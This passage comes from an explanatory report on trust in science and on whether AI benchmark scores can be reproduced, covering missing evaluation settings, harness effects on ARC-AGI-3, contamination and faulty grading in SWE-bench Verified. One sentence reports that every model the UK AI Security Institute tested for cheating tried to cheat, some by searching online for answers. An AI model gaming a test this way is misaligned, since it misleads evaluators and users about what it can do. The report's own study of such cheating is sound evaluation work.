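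Other events can also offset a loss of trust. The share of people with a lot of trust in scientists rose by nine points between 2018 and 2020, as the pandemic began. Replication failures could have been lowering trust even as the total rose. Researchers can't measure that effect from a trend line alone, because it doesn't show what trust would have been without the failures.

For similar reasons, nobody can blame a falling trend on replication failures. In the United States, Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, when people were arguing about vaccines, masks and lockdowns. Democrats' confidence hardly changed between 2020 and 2025. News about replication could have produced this pattern by itself only if it had reached or persuaded members of only one party. Confidence in the police, business leaders and elected officials, whose problems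 had nothing to do with replication, also fell over the same period.

Part of the party gap may come from changes in who supports each party. James Druckman, a political scientist whom Pearson interviewed, argues that groups with lower trust in science, especially religious people, have moved towards the Republicans, while university graduates have moved towards the Democrats. These shifts can change each party's average trust even if no individual's trust changes.

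Worldwide, trust in science seems to depend partly on people's finances and healthcare. Gale reports in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* that strong trust in science fell by 16 points between 2020 and 2025 among people struggling financially and by 10 points among those living comfortably. People with confidence in their local hospitals trust science more. John-Arne Røttingen, who runs Wellcome, thinks the politics of the pandemic probably contributed to the decline, but the survey does not establish the cause.

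Party politics can change trust faster than any text about replication has in an experiment. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of American adults who trusted health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) fell from 77% to 50%, according to SSRS's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026). The agency had come under new political leadership. HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026) reports that trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans.

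Assuming a bell curve, the fall among Democrats is about 1.8 standard deviations, at least six times the usual effect of bad news about a whole field. The comparison is loose because the question was about one agency's advice. The fall may also have been partly reasonable, because the agency's leaders and recommendations had changed.

### News that science is "broken"

The way journalists report failures may matter more than whether people have heard the term "replication crisis". In early 2019, Ophir and Jamieson (2021), in *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science*, randomly assigned 4,497 American adults to read one of five stories. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where they did the work, describes the stories:

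- A discovery story told of progress in using immunotherapy against leukaemia.
- A retraction story described claims about eating behaviour that a journal had withdrawn.
- A "crisis" story reported an "alarming increase in the number of retractions".
- A "problem explored" story followed psychologists who were looking for ways to make their studies more reliable.
- The control group read about baseball.

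Trust in scientists was highest among people who read about a discovery and lowest among those who read about a crisis, according to The Journalist's Resource's *By changing their framing of scientific failures and discoveries, journalists can bolster trust in science*. Stories about problems lowered trust and led to more negative beliefs about scientists. The crisis story had the widest effects, and the retraction and "problem explored" stories had fewer.

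The effects were small. Support for science funding did not change significantly, and this result is more informative than it would be in a smaller experiment. With about 900 people per group, Ophir and Jamieson had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.13 standard deviations in a simple comparison of two groups. Any effect of one story on attitudes to funding was therefore probably slight.

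Ophir told the University at Buffalo (2021) that putting a failure in context can reduce the harm. The experiment only partly supports this. The "problem explored" story did less damage than the crisis story, but it was about psychologists improving their methods, while the crisis story was about a rise in retractions. To isolate the effect of context, researchers would have to report the same failure twice, once with an explanation of how science corrects errors and once without.

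Some of the questions also treat a favourable opinion of science as the desirable one. Participants rated how often scientists catch and correct mistakes in a flawed study before publishing it, from "rarely" to "often". Given how many papers SCORE's analysts could not precisely reproduce, an answer closer to "rarely" may be more accurate. Jamieson is right that a few failures do not prove that science as a whole is broken, but the experiment did not compare participants' answers with the actual rate, so it cannot show whether they became too pessimistic.

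Among readers who thought the crisis or "problem explored" story was typical of science, those with high trust in scientists were more likely to believe that science corrects itself, and those with low trust were less likely to. This resembles the division between AfD supporters and other Germans, who drew opposite lessons from the same failures. The result for readers is only a correlation, because the experimenters could not randomly assign people's trust or their sense of what is typical.

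Scientists share the blame with journalists for the crisis story. In an earlier study of press coverage, Jamieson found that scientists had written 34% of the articles presenting science as broken, and that only 29% of those articles mentioned that science corrects itself. Articles about discoveries were the most common kind, so a typical reader may still have a more favorable view of science than the replication record justifies.

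### How governments have used the crisis

Some public bodies have responded to irreproducible research by studying the problem or funding efforts to check findings. The German Research Foundation issued a statement on replicability in 2017, and the US Defense Department's research agency funded SCORE. Others have used the problem as a reason to limit which research can guide policy.

In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed basing major regulations on studies whose underlying data were public. Supporters said that people who must obey a costly rule should be able to check the evidence for it. Opponents replied that many studies of pollution and health use confidential medical records, so the proposal would lead the agency to ignore sound research. The agency adopted a modified version in January 2021, and a federal court struck it down within weeks.

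President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, claims that most researchers believe science faces a reproducibility crisis, and that public confidence in scientists "has fallen significantly" in five years. It requires all federal agencies to rely on science that is reproducible, transparent and open about uncertainty, among other criteria. Agency heads or the senior officials they appoint decide whether someone has broken the rules, and can correct the agency's scientific information.

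Defenders of the order can point out that scientific reformers have asked for most of these practices for years. Taxpayers pay for federal research and live under the policies based on it, so they have a strong claim to see the data and models. Voluntary reform has been slow, and most papers SCORE checked had no data available. A standard has no effect unless somebody enforces it, and agency heads answer to an elected president.

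Many critics accept the principles but object to who enforces them. Every study has some weakness, so an official who dislikes a finding can usually name a criterion that it fails. Researchers cannot repeat an oil spill or an epidemic to satisfy a demand for replication, yet governments need evidence about both. Critics also doubt the administration's motive. Pearson reports that the administration justifies cutting research budgets and rejecting evidence-based medical advice partly by claiming that science is untrustworthy.

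The order is right that public confidence fell, from 87% in April 2020 to 76% in October 2024 in Pew's surveys. But the timing and the party divide give little reason to think that irreproducible research caused the fall. The order's claim about replication itself is better supported, since about half of the social-science findings tested in SCORE failed to replicate. However, that average is weak evidence about any particular study, and even weaker evidence about fields that SCORE did not test. An agency that sets a study aside needs evidence about that study, and it should apply the same standard to research that supports its own policies.

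## Can outsiders reproduce the scores that AI developers publish?

In some ways, an AI score should be easier to reproduce than a social-science result. Many benchmarks are public and anyone can pay to use most leading models, whereas SCORE's analysts could find data for only about a quarter of the papers they checked. But developers often say little about the setup behind the scores they publish.

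### What an outsider would need to know

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as an observation that depends on the model, the benchmark version, the prompting or agent procedure, the computing budget, the judge and the date, plus some random error. Someone planning a rerun would need these details:

| What to record | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
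| Exact model version and test date | A company can update a model without changing its name |
| Benchmark version and the tasks actually run | Leaving out tasks that crashed changes the average |
| Prompt | Instructions and worked examples help some models more than others |
| Sampling settings | These control how random the model's choice of words is |
| Tools and agent software | A model that can run code may solve tasks that it otherwise could not |
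| Time and length limits | An answer that hits the limit usually counts as wrong |
| Grader | Two graders may mark the same answer differently |
| Number of runs, and how the evaluator combined them | A best result is higher than an average |

The last row can change a score a great deal. A model that solves each task half the time will average about 50% over five runs, but it will score about 97% if the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of the five runs succeeds.

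In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked how often such details accompany published scores. They gathered 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure. They then checked whether a minimal set of fields needed for a rerun had been reported. For ordinary tests, they looked only for the temperature (a sampling setting that controls randomness) and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, they also looked for the agent software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

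At least one of these fields was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits were missing every time.

The true situation could be better or worse than 96.5% suggests. The minimal set leaves out the hardware and the random seed, a number that can make a model's random choices repeatable, so a result that passes the check may still be impossible to rerun exactly. On the other hand, the database relies on volunteers' contributions, automatic converters and copies of leaderboards, so it may lack settings that developers did publish, for example in a paper's appendix. A missing temperature is also fairly harmless if the evaluator used the model's default, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks independently, does for its own tests.

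Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, so hardly anyone had checked anyone else's score. Most of the single reports came from outsiders. Scores that only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks, where the setup has the most influence. They made up 15.1% of the results for those benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones.

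Both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries had only 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' entries had 0.0%. This comparison is fairer than one across the whole database because both parties tested the same models on the same benchmarks. Part of the gap may still reflect how the results reached the database, since evaluation software can export its settings automatically and a launch announcement cannot.

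When several organisations did report comparable scores, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of the differences may be errors in the database. For example, a model listed as Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% in one organisation's test and 61.8% in another's, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can match names incorrectly and that their 5% threshold does not account for chance variation.

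### How close should a rerun come?

Even a careful rerun seldom gives exactly the original number, so an outsider has to know how large a gap chance can produce. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model gets 70% of 500 questions right, and treat those questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the model's accuracy on the whole pool, is:

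√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.020, or about 2 percentage points

The model's accuracy on the whole pool is therefore probably between 66% and 74%. Smaller tests are less precise. GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, has only 198 questions, so a score in the high seventies has a standard error of about 3 points.

This calculation applies to replication on new questions. A second run on the same 500 questions should usually score closer to the first, because only the model's answers can change. Suppose the model always answers 300 of the questions correctly, always fails 100, and has an even chance on the other 100. Its average score is still 70%, but individual runs will typically differ from that average by about 1 point. Averaging 20 runs cuts this variation to about 0.2 points. The uncertainty from the choice of questions stays at about 1.8 points however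 many times the evaluator repeats them.

Comparing two models takes more information than their scores. Suppose model A gets 70% on the 500 questions and model B gets 73%. If B solves 25 questions that A misses, and A solves 10 that B misses, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 1.2 points, so B's lead is unlikely to be luck. If B solves 55 that A misses, and A solves 40 that B misses, the difference is the same but its standard error is about 1.9 points, so luck is a reasonable explanation. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the evaluator publishes the result for each question.

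Agents vary more between runs because an early choice can send a long task in a different direction. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured this variation at Centific, an American AI company. They ran 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, five times with each of five models. The benchmark sorts scores into pass, partial and fail bands. The share of tasks that changed band across the five runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, the range was 27.3% to 42.4%.

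The graders do not seem to have caused this, since each one returned the same verdict all five times the team ran it on the same saved output. The team also excluded runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed computer.

These percentages make agents seem more erratic than they are. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has about a 41% chance of failing at least once in five attempts. The top of the range is also uncertain. In a separate round of tests on the 87 tasks from which the 50 were drawn, only 25.3% changed band for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If that figure is more accurate, the highest rate among the five models on Agents' Last Exam would be about 28%. Sediqin and colleagues report both rounds and say that their measure of instability is only a sample.

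Overall scores change less between runs than results on single tasks do, because some tasks go better on a second run while others go worse. For all five models, these changes nearly cancelled out. But Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, in which a model's overall score varied by up to 6 points depending on which run the evaluator picked.

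For every model, when a task's recorded result was a pass and the task later changed band, the repeat runs scored lower on average than the recorded run. Like published effects in psychology that shrink in replications, the recorded passes had probably benefited from some luck. A developer who shows only an agent's successes will therefore overstate how reliably it succeeds.

Whether this matters depends on what the model is used for. In the 87-task round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. A company that wants an agent to do the same job every day should care about the 12, while a mathematician who needs one correct proof, and can check it, may care more about the 24.

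### What happens when the setup changes?

Missing details would matter less if outsiders could generally reproduce developers' scores, and on at least one test they can. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on a selection of leading models and compared its results with the developers' own. None of the differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence against gross exaggeration on that test, but weaker evidence against small exaggerations. With 198 questions, a developer could probably inflate a score by 4 or 5 points before this kind of comparison detected it.

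GPQA Diamond is also one of the simplest tests to rerun, because an evaluator needs little more than a prompt, a question and four possible answers. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that four popular software libraries for running the test use different prompts, and default temperatures that range from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried several of these prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not significant, and repeat runs with a single setup varied about as much.

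This result makes the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found look less serious for simple tests. If changing the temperature barely affects a modern model's score on multiple-choice questions, an outsider can often come close to the published score without knowing the original temperature.

Agents' scores, by contrast, depend heavily on the agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model its tools and instructions and controls what it sees at each step. Epoch found that changing this software alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Across both models and three kinds of software, scores ranged from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a 15-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

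Scores also depend on how evaluators connect to the model. They usually do so through an *API*, a channel that lets one program send requests to another. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through its own API than through the standard format that most companies support. When anyone can download a model, dozens of companies may offer to run it, and Epoch AI found that the choice of company was the largest source of variation in its results. Some companies cut answers short or set a lower limit on their length than advertised. With one connection, the setting for how long the model should reason never reached the model, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

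Epoch's experiment somewhat exaggerates the damage, because Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries. For its public leaderboard, Epoch normally fixes such errors before reporting a score, but an evaluator can only fix errors it notices. Other causes are even harder to notice. Anthropic has observed that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly and some tasks have time limits, although it has not measured the effect formally.

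An outsider who gets a lower score than the developer, like a psychologist whose replication fails, can't tell from the result alone why the two results differ. A full description of the setup would let the outsider rule out unrecorded differences and look for technical faults in the rerun.

Technical problems affect developers too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with the computers the agents worked on. If a model scores 70% on 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be between about 67% and 71%. OpenAI disclosed how many tasks it ran, so readers can account for this uncertainty.

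### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but it also scored 70.3% on the same benchmark. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published both results (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. The player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses compared with people who tried the same games.

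The two scores come from different setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written about the previous version of the model, describes both. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must write notes to keep information for later. The "provider adapter" setup uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

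The 70.3% therefore measures how well Astra plays when it can rely only on its own notes, under the same conditions as every other model. The 100% measures how well it plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. The 100% is more relevant to a programmer who plans to use those features, while the 70.3% is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree over whether the standard setup is fair. ARC Prize argues that a truly general intelligence should manage with a minimal interface, and that a shared interface lets people compare models on the same terms. OpenAI replies that every benchmark measures the technical setup along with the model. An interface that discards a model's reasoning after each action can disadvantage some models much more than others, even if it is identical for all of them.

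The dispute affects which model comes first. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 38.3% with the two memory features switched on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded with a sensible rule that bars developers from using software designed for the benchmark but lets them use general features open to all their customers, provided they report the settings and the cost.

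ARC Prize's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how far a setup can change the effect of other settings. It tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
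| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort level moves the score by as much as 45 points with the standard setup, but by about 3 with the adapter. Someone who tried to reproduce one of these scores knowing only the model's name and the benchmark could be off by more than 80 points.

The adapter was also cheaper at every level, so the extra points did not come from spending more money. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with it for about $4,100 and 70.3% without it for about $24,200.

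ARC Prize labels its two setups clearly, but the labels are easily lost. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% near the top. Many news stories then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a very large gain of 55 points, but the mismatched comparison made it look like 92.

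Published scores can also change after launch. TNW reports that a *Fortune* journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. Astra's rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry a few points of noise, depending on the model version, the software and the run. That is true, and a good reason to publish a margin of error. Two Stanford researchers who looked up the internal test found that OpenAI's documentation did not give the number of test items, so readers could not calculate a margin themselves.

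### Would better records help?

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule for benchmarks of programming ability: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, each score should come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests impose, any steps taken to limit leaked questions, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, that part should also have its own score.

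Ganhotra's list is mostly about the quality of the test. To reproduce a score, outsiders also need the settings and a log of each run. Epoch AI already publishes much of this, including its default settings, the code that defines its tasks, and logs that show what a model wrote. Such logs let outsiders check a surprising score for cut-off answers or grading errors without paying to run the test again.

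One score may not be enough when a result depends heavily on the setup. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that outside auditors run both a standard setup and the developer's preferred one, and publish both scores when the model launches. ARC Prize now does this for its own benchmark. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the performance depends on the software around the model.

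The main objection to requiring fuller records of evaluations is cost, which comes mostly from repeating tests. Evaluation software can save the settings, the number of runs and the result for each question almost for free. But five standard runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $121,000, at $24,200 a run. Epoch AI saved money in its comparison of API companies by running each model only four times, although 8 to 32 runs are usual for a test like GPQA Diamond. A rule that required many repeats of every test would leave evaluation to developers and a few well-funded outsiders.

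Developers have reasons to withhold some details. Full logs reveal the test questions, which creates a risk of contamination, and developers may want to keep their prompts and tools from competitors. Neither reason explains why a developer would leave out the number of questions or the length limit.

Paperwork is also a burden, and Reuel and colleagues note that AI developers have not widely adopted earlier documentation forms. The researchers therefore fill in their own evaluation cards automatically from existing records and show readers which fields are empty. They do not grade developers, partly because a complete card does not prove that a test is good. A developer could carefully document a test that measures the wrong thing, and readers might take the full card as a sign of quality. The psychology experiments support this concern, since participants rewarded a researcher almost as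 much for promising some reforms as for promising many.

Good records also would not make evaluators independent of one another. Costa audited 71 measurements that people use to track AI progress and found that 52 (73.2%) came from a single programme at METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. The sample does not cover every such measurement, and Costa does not criticise METR's work. But the 52 results share tasks and methods, so they may also share errors. Someone who reproduced all of them exactly would still learn little about whether different tasks would give similar results.

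An audit trail also can't help much when the benchmark is private. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. According to Ganhotra, the announcement did not describe what the test contained or how anyone had checked it, and gave no scores for other companies' models. Outsiders could not reproduce that result without OpenAI's tasks, even with unlimited money and the exact settings.

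## How do leaked questions and faulty grading distort an AI benchmark score?

A score that outsiders can reproduce may still be badly wrong, because rerunning the benchmark repeats the effects of leaked questions and mistakes in the answer key.

### How answers reach a model

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the internet, where many benchmarks are also published. In the simplest kind of contamination, the training data includes a web page with an exact copy of a question and its answer. For some benchmarks, the answers were online before the benchmark existed. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, are software problems that programmers had already fixed in public.

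A paraphrase can have the same effect. A model can learn the answer to a maths problem from a translation, a version with different names or a forum discussion of the solution, even if its training data doesn't include the original wording.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. If customers compare models on school maths problems, a developer can add thousands of new ones to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it malpractice. The model has not seen the actual questions and may have become better at such problems. But the practice distorts comparisons, since one family of models can look better than another only because its developer prepared it more for the test.

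An agent with internet access can look up answers during the test. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that some had searched the internet for solutions.

One way to look for copied answers is to run the same test with and without web search. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, solved 21 with it and 26 without. Each agent took each version of the test only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. Even a much higher score with web search would not have proved copying, since an agent might have used it to look up formulas, as physicists do.

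Evaluators can also leak questions, because they have to send them to a company to test a model that runs on its servers. Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out an earlier leak, because some of the physicists who contributed problems had used AI tools to help solve them.

### What a leak does to the score

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the test items and gets all of them right. It answers the remaining items correctly at a rate p, which is its true ability. Then:

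score = c + (1 − c)p

If p = 0.60 and c = 0.25, the score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. The leak adds 10 percentage points, which is about five times the standard error on a 500-question test.

A leak adds c(1 − p) to a model's score, where c is the share of items memorised and p is the model's true ability, so the same leak helps a weak model more than a strong one. With a quarter of the items memorised, a model with a true ability of 0.60 gains 10 points, while one with a true ability of 0.95 gains only 1.25. Leaks can also reverse a ranking. An uncontaminated model with a true ability of 0.65 would score 65, 5 points below the weaker model's inflated 70.

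Anyone who knew c could correct the score, since p = (score − c) / (1 − c). Without it, a published score of 70% is compatible with very different abilities:

| Share of items memorised | True ability behind a score of 70% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% |

The formula is too simple because it treats memory as all or nothing. A model may have seen a question in training but not retained the answer, or retained only one useful detail. If the model in the example got only 80% of the leaked items right, its score would be 0.65, and the leak would add 5 points instead of 10.

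This is one reason why c is rarely known. Another is that outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. Developers can search their own data, and *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls on them to publish what they find. But such a search finds only the test items that appeared in recognisable form. It can miss paraphrases, and it cannot show how many items the model memorised.

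### Looking for leaks

The most direct way to find leaked questions is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes two common versions. Developers remove training text that shares too many runs of consecutive words with the test questions, or they use software to compare passages by meaning. Word matching misses paraphrases and translations. Comparing by meaning catches more of them, but with a loose threshold it also removes harmless text on the same topic.

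Outsiders without the training data can test whether a model has memorised a benchmark by giving it the beginning of a test item and checking whether it can supply the rest, or by measuring the probability it assigns to the item's exact wording. Zhang and colleagues measured this probability for GSM8k, a widely used set of school maths problems. Models that assigned its wording a higher probability tended to do worse on a fresh version of the test, with a rank correlation of about 0.6.

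That correlation is fairly strong, but it leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in ranks unexplained. A model may benefit from having trained on an answer that it can't recite, and a developer can train a model not to recite text. A model will also assign a high probability to a predictable question that it never trained on. Even word-for-word recall proves only that the model trained on the item, not that this raised its score, since a strong model might have solved it anyway.

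Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on test items from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. This works well for dated material such as competition problems. If the model does much better on the older items, it may have memorised some of them. But the newer problems may be harder, and a "new" problem may be an old one with different numbers. The stated cutoff can also be misleading if the developer kept training the model on later data. For a recently released model, there may be too few new items to detect any but a very large difference.

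### Writing the test again

Because of these problems, some researchers have replicated a benchmark by writing a new test using the same method as the original. If models score lower on the new test, either their old scores were inflated or the new test is harder.

In the classic example from image recognition, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a decade of competition on the same test images had produced models that were good only at those images. The researchers collected 10,000 new photographs of a similar age from Flickr, which ImageNet's creators had also used, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

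Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The order of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old test would thus score about 69% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would score about 58%, widening the gap between them from 10 points to 11. The later, more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost as well as they had on the old test.

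This supported the rankings but cast doubt on the scores, because a small difference in how people selected photographs had changed the result by more than 10 points. The study also dealt with a milder problem than today's. The image models had been trained on a known set of pictures, and the main worry was that researchers had tuned them too closely to the test. Nobody suspected that the models had learned the answers from the internet.

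Zhang and colleagues tested language models in the same way. They had people write 1,205 new school maths problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, and used no AI in case it introduced leaked material. They also did more to show that the new test was no harder. People picked out the one new problem in a group of five 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k scored about the same on both tests.

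Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's, showed a drop at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the contaminated models had learned some real maths. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have seen before.

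The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able to solve the problems without memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's strongest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula also supports this explanation, since a model with a true ability of 0.95 that had memorised a quarter of the old test would lose only 1.25 points on the new one, too little for tests of this size to reliably distinguish from chance. GSM1k therefore shows that the leading models' scores were roughly right, but not that they had never been trained on GSM8k.

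The rankings of models changed more than they had for ImageNet. Because the drops differed between models, two models with the same score on GSM8k could be several points apart on GSM1k. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the developers of these models had mainly been aiming for a high GSM8k score.

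In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that benchmarks were always more useful for ranking models than for measuring their accuracy. In the ImageNet period, rankings carried over well to other sets of images, while accuracy figures did not. With language models, even the rankings are in doubt, because nobody outside the company that built a model knows how much it was trained for the test. Hardt compares this to choosing between a better student who did not prepare and a worse one who did.

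Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that benchmarks often rank models in contradictory orders even when they are meant to measure similar skills, and that this training makes the rankings agree. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieves much the same agreement, for example between GSM8k and another maths test, without a separate set of training examples.

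The method is limited because outsiders can easily retrain a model only if they can download it, which rules out many of the leading ones. It also measures what a model could do after further training, whereas most customers use a model as it comes. The paper's 2026 version accepts that ordinary testing is still useful for evaluating models as they come. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summed up Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable."

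### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and faulty grading. Each task gives a model a description of a problem in a public software project and the code from before the problem was fixed. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The original benchmark had many unfair tasks, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from it, with three engineers per task, and kept 500.

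Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task.

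Auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they reviewed, or about 82. In about 49, the tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions. One task's tests, for example, required a new function to have a specific name that the description never mentioned. In about 26 others, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out. The remaining 7 or so had other problems.

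The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. That figure is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, and those 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, but unfair tests probably affect those less, since o3 could usually solve them. If the 82 tasks were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score anyone could honestly get.

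Unfair tests also make leaked answers more useful, because a model that has seen the original solution may know an unmentioned requirement that a programmer couldn't guess. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the software's developers had added this setting around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months, but nobody knows how many of them GPT-5.2 solved from memory.

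OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description and the official solution, then had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. A further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had given away too much in its questions. OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks:

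- Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the fix word for word, when told only the task's identification number.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment that a programmer had left in the code.
- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a short hint.

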